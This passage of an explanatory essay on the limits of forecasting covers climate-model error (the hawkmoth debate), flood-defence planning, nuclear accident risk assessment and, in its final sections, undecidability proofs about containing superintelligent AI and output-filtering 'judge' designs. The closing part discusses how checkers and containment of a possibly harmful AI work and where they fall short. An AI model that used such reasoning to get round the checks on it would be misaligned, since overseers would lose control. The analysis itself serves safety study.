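The casino's errors do not cancel out. Suppose one interval has a true probability of 10% and another 2%, and the model swaps them. The casino then pays £50 on a winning £1 bet on the first and £10 on the second. A gambler who bets £1 on each will receive, on average, 0.10 × £50 = £5 from the first and 0.02 × £10 = £0.20 from the second, so the casino takes £2 and pays out £5.20. An insurer that sets premiums from a slightly wrong model could lose money in the same way, mostly on events that it considered very unlikely.

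Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest offering less generous odds. When the casino treated no event as less than 5% likely, only two gamblers still made money, and with a 20% minimum none did. But the numbers behind these odds are no longer probabilities. For example, if an event is rated at 95% and its opposite is raised from 5% to 20%, the two add up to 115%. The usual rules for making decisions don't apply to such numbers.

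A forecaster might instead average over many models, as UKCP09 did to some extent. Frigg and colleagues reply that nobody can list every possible model or find a non-arbitrary way to weight them, and that the listed models may all be wrong. This is a fair reason not to call the average a true probability, but a weaker reason not to use it. An ensemble that added random errors of up to 0.005 each week would include the pond's actual path, but its forecasts would be much vaguer, and the forecaster would need to know roughly how large the model's errors are.

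### What theorems about structural stability show

One pond example cannot establish a general limit, so the critics turned to mathematics. A system is structurally stable if every slightly altered version of it has the same pattern of motion, up to a continuous relabelling of the states. Smooth systems with two continuously changing variables are normally stable, but they cannot be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems with more variables have no structurally stable system near them.

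Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is stable. They acknowledge that the last step of their argument, from instability to diverging probabilities, is plausible but, as far as they know, not rigorously proven.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have criticized the argument in a series of papers, beginning with *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016). *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg, 2016) treats the case as an argument by analogy, which is only as strong as the resemblance between climate models and the pond. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) compares the mathematics of sensitive dependence and structural instability. Under sensitive dependence, almost every nearby starting state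 diverges exponentially. Structural instability means only that some nearby system has a different pattern of motion. It does not establish how many do, how large the difference is, or whether it appears within a decade or a million years. Some of the nearby systems may also make no physical sense.

Two systems can share a pattern of motion without giving similar forecasts, as the pond and its model show. Both rules send a density of 0 to 0, 0.5 to 1, and 1 to 0, so by a standard theorem about maps with a single hump, they have the same pattern of motion. Yet the model's forecast fails when it starts from the correct density of 0.2. Starting it at 0.19807 would keep it within about 0.002 of the real pond for all eight weeks, but nobody could choose that value without knowing the true rule or the later densities. Conversely, a model with a different pattern of motion may forecast well enough.

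Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, defends a more modest version of the critics' view. He argues that a difference in pattern can matter even if nobody can give a rate for it, as when a model lacks a stable state into which the real climate could tip. He sees the unknown time scales as a reason to investigate them. But he rejects structural stability as a requirement for all climate models, since it might disqualify most of them, and asks only that the particular projection be stable enough for its purpose. He also finds that the two sides agree on more than their language suggests, since both accept that structural model error is a real concern in some cases and disagree only over how many. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that Winsberg's criticisms fail and that structural model error limits, in principle, the probability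 forecasts made with a structurally unstable model.

### Long-run statistics and a changing climate

The casino takes bets on the density in a particular week, which is like forecasting the weather. UKCP09 instead projected statistics for 30-year periods. It gave probabilities for how hot the hottest day of a typical summer would be in the 2080s, but not for the weather on any given date.

In the pond, small errors in the equations affect statistics of this kind far less. Over many years, the density is above 0.9 in about 20.5% of weeks under the model and about 20.3% under the true rule. A planner who needed to know how often the pond would be crowded could safely use the model despite its error. Nabergall and colleagues accept that small changes in a model's structure can greatly change ensemble predictions, but they question how common such cases are.

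Frigg and colleagues had already observed that the two distributions look alike again by weeks 16 and 32. They cautioned against relying on this because other pairs of similar systems may have quite different long-run statistics, and because greenhouse gases keep changing the real climate, so it has no fixed long-run statistics. The second reason is more serious for planners, since a model can reproduce the rainfall of the past 50 years and still be wrong about how rainfall will respond to warming.

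Climate models project some quantities more reliably than others. All of them project average global warming as carbon dioxide rises, because the gas traps heat regardless of daily weather. Rainfall in one valley also depends on where storms travel and how clouds form, which models represent less well. Lam cites an estimate by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton that, in longer-range projections of decade-average surface temperature, disagreement between models contributes more uncertainty than natural variability does.

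The pond example shows that a nearly correct model can give inaccurate probabilities at some forecast ranges. It does not show that tiny errors make 30-year averages unreliable, and no theorem shows this either. But the errors in climate models are not tiny, so the warning about UKCP09 holds even if Winsberg and his colleagues are right about the hawkmoth effect. Planners also cannot count on the next model to be more accurate, because a more realistic nonlinear model can follow the real system less closely than the one it replaced, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

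### Choosing a flood defence without agreed probabilities

Several planning methods, most of them developed independently of the hawkmoth dispute, avoid the need for exact probabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out one such method, robust decision making, in 2003. Analysts using it start with the possible decisions rather than a forecast. They test each option against many plausible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and prefer an option that does acceptably well in most of those futures.

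Suppose a town needs a sea wall, and four models project that the sea will rise by 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 metres by 2080. The town has three options:

- a low wall, which copes with a rise of 0.5 metres and costs £40 million
- a high wall, which copes with 1.2 metres and costs £90 million
- a low wall on wide foundations, which costs £55 million and which the town can raise to the height of the high wall later for another £45 million

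If the sea outgrows the wall, flooding costs £150 million.

| Option | Total cost under the two lower projections | Total cost under the two higher projections | Most that the town could regret its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £40 million | £190 million | £100 million |
| High wall | £90 million | £90 million | £50 million |
| Low wall that can be raised | £55 million | £100 million | £15 million |

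The last column compares each option with the one that would have been cheapest in the same future. The wall that can be raised is never the cheapest, but it never costs more than £15 million above the cheapest option. Let p be the probability that the sea rises by more than 0.5 metres. The average cost, in millions of pounds, is 40 + 150p for the low wall, 90 for the high wall and 55 + 45p for the wall that can be raised. The wall that can be raised is cheapest on average for any p between about 14% and 78%, so two experts who put the probability at 30% and 70% can both recommend it.

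The result depends on the town raising the wall in time. If it doesn't, the third option costs £205 million under the higher projections, more than any other. An adaptive plan therefore specifies what the town will measure and when it must act. If the work takes ten years and the sea rises by at most 15 millimetres a year, the town must start once the rise reaches 0.35 metres, because the sea may rise another 0.15 metres before the work is finished. The choice also depends on the range of models, so the analysts should test a rise of 1.5 metres, which none of the four models projects but which would cause all three walls to fail.

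London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, sets out different sequences of measures for different rates of sea-level rise. The agency monitors the estuary to decide when to move to the next measure. In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the date for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier.

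Planners can also use storylines, which Theodore Shepherd and colleagues described in 2018. A storyline is a physically consistent course of events with no probability attached. A planner might ask what the North Sea surge of 1953, which killed 307 people in England, would do to today's coast if the sea were a metre higher. The answer helps planners find weak points in the defences, but to decide how much to spend on them, someone still has to judge how likely such a surge is. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, argue that experts should make such judgements explicit, including how well they think the model represents the real climate.

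### The 2018 projections and later advice

The Met Office kept local probabilities in its next projections, UKCP18, but presented them as one source of evidence among several. It described them as a measure of how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. It also published 28 simulations of the global climate, 15 from versions of its own model and 13 from other centres, and finer simulations for the UK, eventually on a grid of 2.2 km, which can represent large thunderstorms. It did not assign probabilities to any of these simulations. Most of the Met Office's own global runs lie in the warmer part of the probabilistic range, so a planner who estimated probabilities by counting runs would overestimate the chance of strong warming.

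For London, UKCP18 projected a sea-level rise by 2100 of 0.29 to 0.70 metres under low emissions and 0.53 to 1.15 metres under high emissions. These ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the model-based chance of an outcome outside them is 10%. The accompanying report warned that the real chance may be greater and that nobody can calculate it accurately, and it advised planners to consider more extreme scenarios too. These caveats answer much of the objection to UKCP09, provided users read them along with the numbers.

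In October 2025 the Climate Change Committee, the UK government's statutory adviser, recommended that the country prepare at least for the weather extremes expected if warming reaches 2 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2050, and consider the risks of 4 °C by the end of the century. An engineer can test a design against both levels without estimating how likely each is. But the local effects at each level still come from climate models, so errors in the models' structure can lead the engineer to misjudge how much rain a drain must carry.

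## Nuclear reactor accident probabilities

Nuclear reactors have run for long enough to test some forecasts of how often they will have serious accidents. Analysts make these forecasts using probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident probabilities from lists of the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and the failure rates of parts. The usual measure is the rate of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats so badly that it could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity.

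Neither of the two mathematical limits prevents this calculation. The list of sequences is finite, so a computer can work through it, and the result doesn't depend on knowing a starting state to many decimal places. The forecasts have gone wrong mainly because analysts left out important accidents and were too confident in their totals. The assessments have still been a good way to find weak points in plants, and engineers have added protections that work even against accidents not on the list.

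### A fault tree and an event tree for a power cut

After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating its fuel, so the fuel still needs cooling. Suppose a plant runs its cooling pumps on grid power and has two backup diesel generators. If both generators fail, a steam-driven pump controlled by batteries can cool the fuel for eight hours.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Here the failure is that neither of the plant's two generators starts. Each generator fails to start 2% of the times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 attempts.

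But the generators share a building, a fuel supply and a maintenance crew. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts at once, such as contaminated fuel or a flood. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of each generator's failures, or 0.2% of attempts, which leaves 1.8% for separate causes. Both generators fail if the common cause occurs or if each fails separately:

0.002 + 0.018 × 0.018 ≈ 0.00232.

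With the common cause included, the probability that both generators fail is nearly six times what it would be if their failures were independent. A third generator would make total failure 50 times less likely if failures were independent, but with the common cause it reduces the probability by only about 14%.

An event tree starts from an initial disturbance and works forwards. Suppose the grid connection fails once every 20 years, and that in one in ten of those failures the crew can't restore any power within eight hours.

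| After the grid connection fails | Outcome | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | Safe | Once in 20 years |
| Both fail, and the crew restores power in time | Safe | Once in 9,600 years |
| Both fail, and the crew does not restore power in time | Core damage | Once in 86,000 years |

The last figure comes from multiplying along the branch: 0.05 × 0.00232 × 0.1 is about 0.0000116 per year.

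Real assessments have the same structure but are far larger. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees, 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). No computer could check every combination of events, so analysts' software drops those whose probability falls below a threshold.

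Omitting a branch can cause a larger error than any of these approximations. Suppose the analysts left out a tsunami that strikes once in 1,000 years, cuts the grid connection, floods both generators and leaves the crew a 50% chance of restoring power in time. It would cause core damage once in 2,000 years, 43 times the calculated rate, even though every step of the calculation was correct.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

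The first official estimate of the probability of a reactor accident came from little more than a poll of experts. In 1957 a US government laboratory described an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

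The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) replaced the poll with fault trees and event trees. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took 60 people three years. His team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident that would soon kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total risk.

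Critics disagreed, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. It gave little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, for example, which made reactors look more dangerous, but it treated common-cause failures inadequately, which probably made reactors look safer. The reviewers were certain, however, that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty when it said the probability might be wrong by a factor of five. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them.

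Lewis and colleagues wrote that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete. Analysts therefore need to show that the omissions are small. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the team claimed. In 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks had started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled many safety systems at once.

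The group nonetheless judged the method sound and recommended wider use. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a probability much lower than experience alone could support.

The NRC accepted the review in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the methods to compare designs or rank accident sequences. The electricity industry's research institute later disputed part of the criticism, concluding that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated", according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the estimate with operating experience.

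### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because a gauge suggested that the system held too much water. *Revisiting insights from Three Mile Island Unit 2* (Corradini, Ott and colleagues, 2012) reports that at least 45% of the core melted.

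The Three Mile Island accident helped to restore the reputation of risk assessment, because analysts had warned of this kind of accident. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, as the NRC's historian points out in *The Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC was slow to act on this finding, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues complained that its research and regulation paid too little attention to it.

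At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the main error was in estimating the hazard itself. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and some of the batteries. The cores of three reactors melted within days.

| | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
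| Tsunami in the original design, 1960s | 3.1 metres |
| Tsunami in the owner's revised estimate, 2002 | 5.7 metres |
| Ground around reactors 1 to 4 | 10 metres |
| Highest result of the owner's internal calculation, 2008 | 15.7 metres |
| Flooding in 2011 | About 14 to 15 metres |

The 2008 calculation assumed that a great earthquake could occur offshore from the plant, as a government panel had warned. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, asked an engineering society to study the matter further and had not built higher defences by 2011. Japanese risk assessments had concentrated on failures that begin inside a plant, so they largely left out floods that could disable the main and backup power together.

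About 165,000 people left the area around the plant. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that more than 2,200 of them died from causes such as stress and the closure of hospitals, and cites studies that predict very small health effects from the radiation. A list of consequences can therefore be incomplete in the same way as a list of causes.

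### Predicted and observed rates of core damage

Comparing forecasts with experience requires deciding which accidents to count, and this choice considerably changes the observed rate. Wheatley and colleagues count only core damage at commercial power stations: one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
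|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Cochran (2011), including early reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Visualizing Energy, with Fukushima as one accident | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| US water-cooled power reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The first and last rows use data from Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a reply by NRC staff to critics of these assessments. They report that recent estimates for US plants range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and average about 1 in 20,000, which happens to equal the 1975 estimate.

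A simple test is to ask how likely the record would be if a given forecast were correct. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate and the forecast implies m of them on average, the chance of exactly k is

e^(−m) m^k / k!

A rate of 1 in 100,000 implies an average of 0.15 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and so an 86% chance of none at all.

| Forecast rate | Expected accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
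|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 54 |

The column for three accidents is the fairer test, because the formula assumes that accidents are independent and one wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. It makes a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year very hard to believe for the world's reactors up to the mid-2010s, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with the record. For the United States alone, the average forecast of 1 in 20,000 implies a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, so one accident is only weak evidence against that forecast.

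Siu and colleagues object to pooling reactors at all, because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats every plant as identical and unchanging. Estimates for US plants differ by more than a factor of ten, and owners have made many improvements since 1979. They also deny that risk assessments make predictions. An analyst who says two dice have a 1 in 6 chance of totalling seven has not predicted a seven, and a different total would not prove the analyst wrong.

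The objection to pooling is fair when a regulator has to judge a particular plant. But the dice comparison has a limit, because anyone who saw double six on half of all rolls would stop trusting the stated probabilities. No accident record could count against the forecasts if every accident were treated as an exception, and the sociologist John Downer has argued that nuclear authorities tend to explain away each major accident by blaming an old design, a foreign regulator or a badly done assessment.

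Wheatley and colleagues measure improvement without waiting for more meltdowns by using precursors, events that would have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the chance that each precursor would have ended in core damage, add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, ten precursors with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, spread over 1,000 reactor-years, give a rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years. By this measure, the US rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level similar to current forecasts.

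This is good evidence of improvement but weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. The probabilities for each precursor come from the same type of model that the method is supposed to check, and Wheatley and colleagues accept that it may miss rare, extreme events. They also cite a finding that the NRC's models omitted 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

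Reactors haven't run long enough to test the forecasts for the newest designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who questions manufacturers' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for one design and in two million years for another. By the rule used for flight software, confirming the second estimate would take 6 million reactor-years without an accident, which all the world's reactors together would need about 13,000 years to accumulate.

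### Why the lists are incomplete

Analysts have often added a type of accident to their assessments only after an event or a new study drew attention to it. They developed detailed fire models after the fire at Browns Ferry. Around 1990, a French study found that a reactor that is shut down or running at low power can be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power, and analysts elsewhere then began to include those conditions. The failure rates used for individual parts have been more reliable than the coverage of accident types. Siu and colleagues report that the rates in US assessments have agreed fairly well with experience.

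Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always produce accidents that nobody listed in advance. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves no time to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device creates new ways for parts to interact.

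Other researchers have replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet have excellent safety records because their staff train constantly and routinely report small errors. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it gives no accident rate. It fits Three Mile Island better than Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading lamp and a confusing gauge combined, whereas at Fukushima a single flood disabled the equipment directly.

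Downer describes a different problem, the epistemic accident. Engineers rely on assumptions that they have good reason to believe but cannot fully test, and occasionally one is false. His main example is a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof. Engineers had expected a growing crack to open a small flap in the aircraft's skin and release the pressure safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead. No fault tree built on the original assumption would have included this failure, but engineers could learn from it and change how they inspected older aircraft. Fukushima was only partly an epistemic accident. The assumption that any tsunami would be low was wrong, but the plant's owner had a calculation that contradicted it.

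Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, questions whether a list is the right tool. Analysts doing a risk assessment assume that they can describe the system fully, which means that they know how it works, the description has a manageable number of details, and the system doesn't change before they finish. These conditions hold for a pump but may not hold for a plant with hundreds of staff, because people constantly adjust their work to staff shortages, faulty instruments and deadlines. These adjustments usually keep the plant running safely, but they sometimes combine to cause an accident. Hollnagel's argument is strongest for human actions and organisations, and gives little reason to distrust a calculation about two generators if analysts have considered how both could fail together.

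Perrow and Hollnagel doubt that anyone can describe the whole system, and Downer doubts that anyone can check every assumption behind the description. None of these explanations depends on undecidability or chaos.

### Finding weak points without trusting the total

Defenders of risk assessment can accept most of this, because they value the method mainly for comparing designs and finding weak points. Before 1975, regulators focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team showed that small leaks could matter more, and drew attention to common-cause failures and to equipment not classified as important for safety. According to Siu and colleagues, later assessments revealed the danger of a complete loss of power, and owners changed their plants as a result.

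The plant with two generators shows why a comparison can be more reliable than a total. Suppose the owner moves one generator to a separate building, which reduces the probability of a common-cause failure from 0.2% to 0.05%. Core damage from a power cut becomes about 62% less likely. If the grid fails twice as often as the analysts assumed, both the old and new rates of core damage double, but the reduction is still about 62%.

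But an omitted accident can also distort the comparison. If the tsunami left out of the assessment still floods both buildings, the same change reduces the true risk by less than 2%. Moving a generator uphill would reduce it far more. So although a risk assessment can be good at finding weak points, it can't establish that they are the most important ones.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

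In a well-known paper, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what someone should believe after reading that a catastrophe has a very low probability. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument in the report is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. But the argument might be flawed, which is written ¬A. By the ordinary rules of probability,

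P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, and the reader again chooses 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million. The reader should consider the catastrophe a thousand times more likely than the report does, and nearly all of that probability comes from the second term.

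Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error: they understood the physics but left out one reaction of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8.

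The second term matters much less when the reported probability is higher. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a reactor assessment has missed something that would cause core damage once in 1,000 years. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the annual probability, which raises the total by about a fifth if the reported probability is 1 in 20,000, but makes it about 21 times as high if the reported probability is 1 in 2 million.

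Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or an exotic form of matter. Physicists had replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found that the argument had relied too much on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument and still concluded that the risk was tiny.

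Ord and colleagues calculated how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider would have to be. A disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be below 0.00000015. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no good argument for a figure that low and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word, but they did not claim that the collider was likely to be dangerous.

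They also answered four objections:

- An unreliable argument might mean that the true probability is lower than reported. They reply that when the reported figure is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.
- Some chance of error will always remain. They agree, but independent arguments can reduce it. The collider's safety report gave three reasons why black holes would be harmless, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed.
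- The same reasoning might forbid someone from dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way in which this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky.
- Their own argument might be flawed. They reply that even with a 90% chance that it is, the one in a billion should still become about one in 10 million.

The weakest part of the method is P(X|¬A). If the reader in the first example sets it at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer is only 2 in a billion. A flaw in a proof of safety is not by itself evidence of danger, and the formula cannot be used to estimate how much danger remains. It does show that a reported probability of one in a billion means little until someone has examined how the argument could fail.

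### Protection against accidents missing from the list

Nuclear engineers have long used defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each meant to work if the previous ones fail. Operators try to prevent faults, automatic systems shut the reactor down, emergency systems cool it, and a containment building holds in radioactivity if the core melts. Evacuation plans are the last layer. At Three Mile Island the core melted but the containment held, and the average dose to nearby residents was about a hundredth of what they receive from natural sources in a year. The layers protect against unforeseen accidents only if no single cause can defeat several of them. The flood at Fukushima Daiichi defeated several.

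Safety margins allow for errors in the estimated hazard. Another Japanese company expected a tsunami of about 3 metres at its Onagawa plant but built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. The wave there in 2011 reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, where the cores melted, one of four external power lines survived. The staff used it and laid about 9 kilometres of temporary cable by hand to restore cooling.

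After 2011 the NRC required US plants to prepare for a complete loss of normal power and cooling, whatever the cause. Owners bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where a flood or earthquake was unlikely to destroy them all. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment that can reach any plant within about a day. If the crew of the example plant could connect a portable pump in time in 80% of cases, core damage would be one-fifth as likely, including after a tsunami that nobody had listed. The benefit would be smaller if the tsunami also blocked the roads or injured the crew.

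Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, takes a different approach to finding what the lists leave out. She argues that many accidents happen without any part failing, because parts that work as designed interact unsafely. Her method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four steps, which the stuck valve at Three Mile Island can illustrate:

1. Define the losses and hazards. Here the hazard is too little water around the core.
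2. Draw who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. The operators control the valve and the emergency water, and rely on a lamp and a gauge.
3. Find control actions that would be unsafe if someone took them, omitted them, mistimed them or stopped them too soon. One is reducing the emergency water while the valve is open.
4. Ask why someone might do this. The lamp shows the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position, so operators could believe it was closed.

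The remedy is to measure the valve's position, and analysts can recommend it without estimating how often a valve sticks. In a 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons with older techniques, STPA found the same accident scenarios and many others, especially ones involving software. In some cases it was the only method that found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These results are encouraging, though they come from the method's developers, and analysts using STPA cannot prove that their list is complete either. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an owner who can't afford every remedy still needs a risk assessment, or some other judgement of likelihood, to decide which to do first.

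## Proofs that no procedure can certify every AI system as safe

Reactor forecasts went wrong for reasons unrelated to undecidability. Several researchers have argued that undecidability does limit predictions about advanced AI, because a proof based on the halting problem rules out a general test for harmful programs. Some conclude that nobody could safely contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds.

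The central theorem is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Developers can use a checker that rejects some harmless systems, or build systems whose safety is easier to prove. They still have to define harm in a form that a checker can use, which is often the harder problem. Undecidability would matter more in practice if AI systems came to resemble programs written to defeat their checkers. Several later papers claim broader limits, but those limits depend heavily on how each paper defines safety, and some of the papers claim more than they prove.

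### The harm theorem of 2021

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, start from favourable conditions. Engineers have completely isolated a superintelligent AI, have an exact definition of harm to humans, and want to decide whether to let the AI act. They need two procedures:

- Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.
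- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm reports harm, and otherwise allows it.

The proof that Harm cannot exist is the wrapper argument for Rice's theorem, with harm to humans as the forbidden act. For any program T and input I, a program called HaltHarm runs T on I in isolation, then harms humans if that run ends. Deciding whether HaltHarm harms humans, as Harm is supposed to do, would therefore solve the halting problem. Control cannot exist either, because whether it blocked HaltHarm would also show whether T halts on I.

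Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its instructions include at least one act that harms humans in a finite time. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could hardly avoid being this general. They conclude that proof methods for restricted kinds of programs, such as train-scheduling software, cannot help contain a superintelligent machine.

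The proof does not show that a system's safety is undecidable just because the system can carry out any computation. A program that runs any code a user submits and then deletes the result can simulate every other program, yet a short proof can show that it harms nobody. The proof also has little to do with intelligence. HaltHarm adds only a single harmful act to T, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so the theorem applies equally to an office clerk who follows arbitrary written instructions.

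The proof also depends on the definition of containment, which requires Control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A procedure that blocks every harmful run but also some harmless ones is still possible. Astrée, the analyser that Airbus used on its flight software, involves a similar compromise. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but with a sound analysis, all of those errors can be false alarms.

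### Systems built from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended, but argue that designers don't have to start with an arbitrary system. If designers combine components that have a proven property, and do so only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system has the property too. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way.

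Melo and colleagues mainly consider whether an AI system halts. A typical neural network always does, because it has a finite number of layers of additions, multiplications and simple functions, and each layer takes a fixed amount of computation. A language model runs such a network repeatedly to generate text and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers stop it after a set number of steps. This limit doesn't guarantee that an agent halts, because an agent runs the model in an outer loop, choosing actions until it has finished a task. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

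Anyone can then check a system that always halts, in principle, by trying every input. For a network with an L-bit input, this takes 2^L runs. A prompt of only 40 characters has 320 bits and therefore about 10^96 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues accept that this is impractical and propose a filter:

1. The AI system receives an input and produces an output.
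2. A "judge" function examines both and returns true or false.
3. If the judge returns true, the output goes ahead. If not, the system substitutes a standard output that the judge accepts.

The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does, and the proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

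### What the judge function takes for granted

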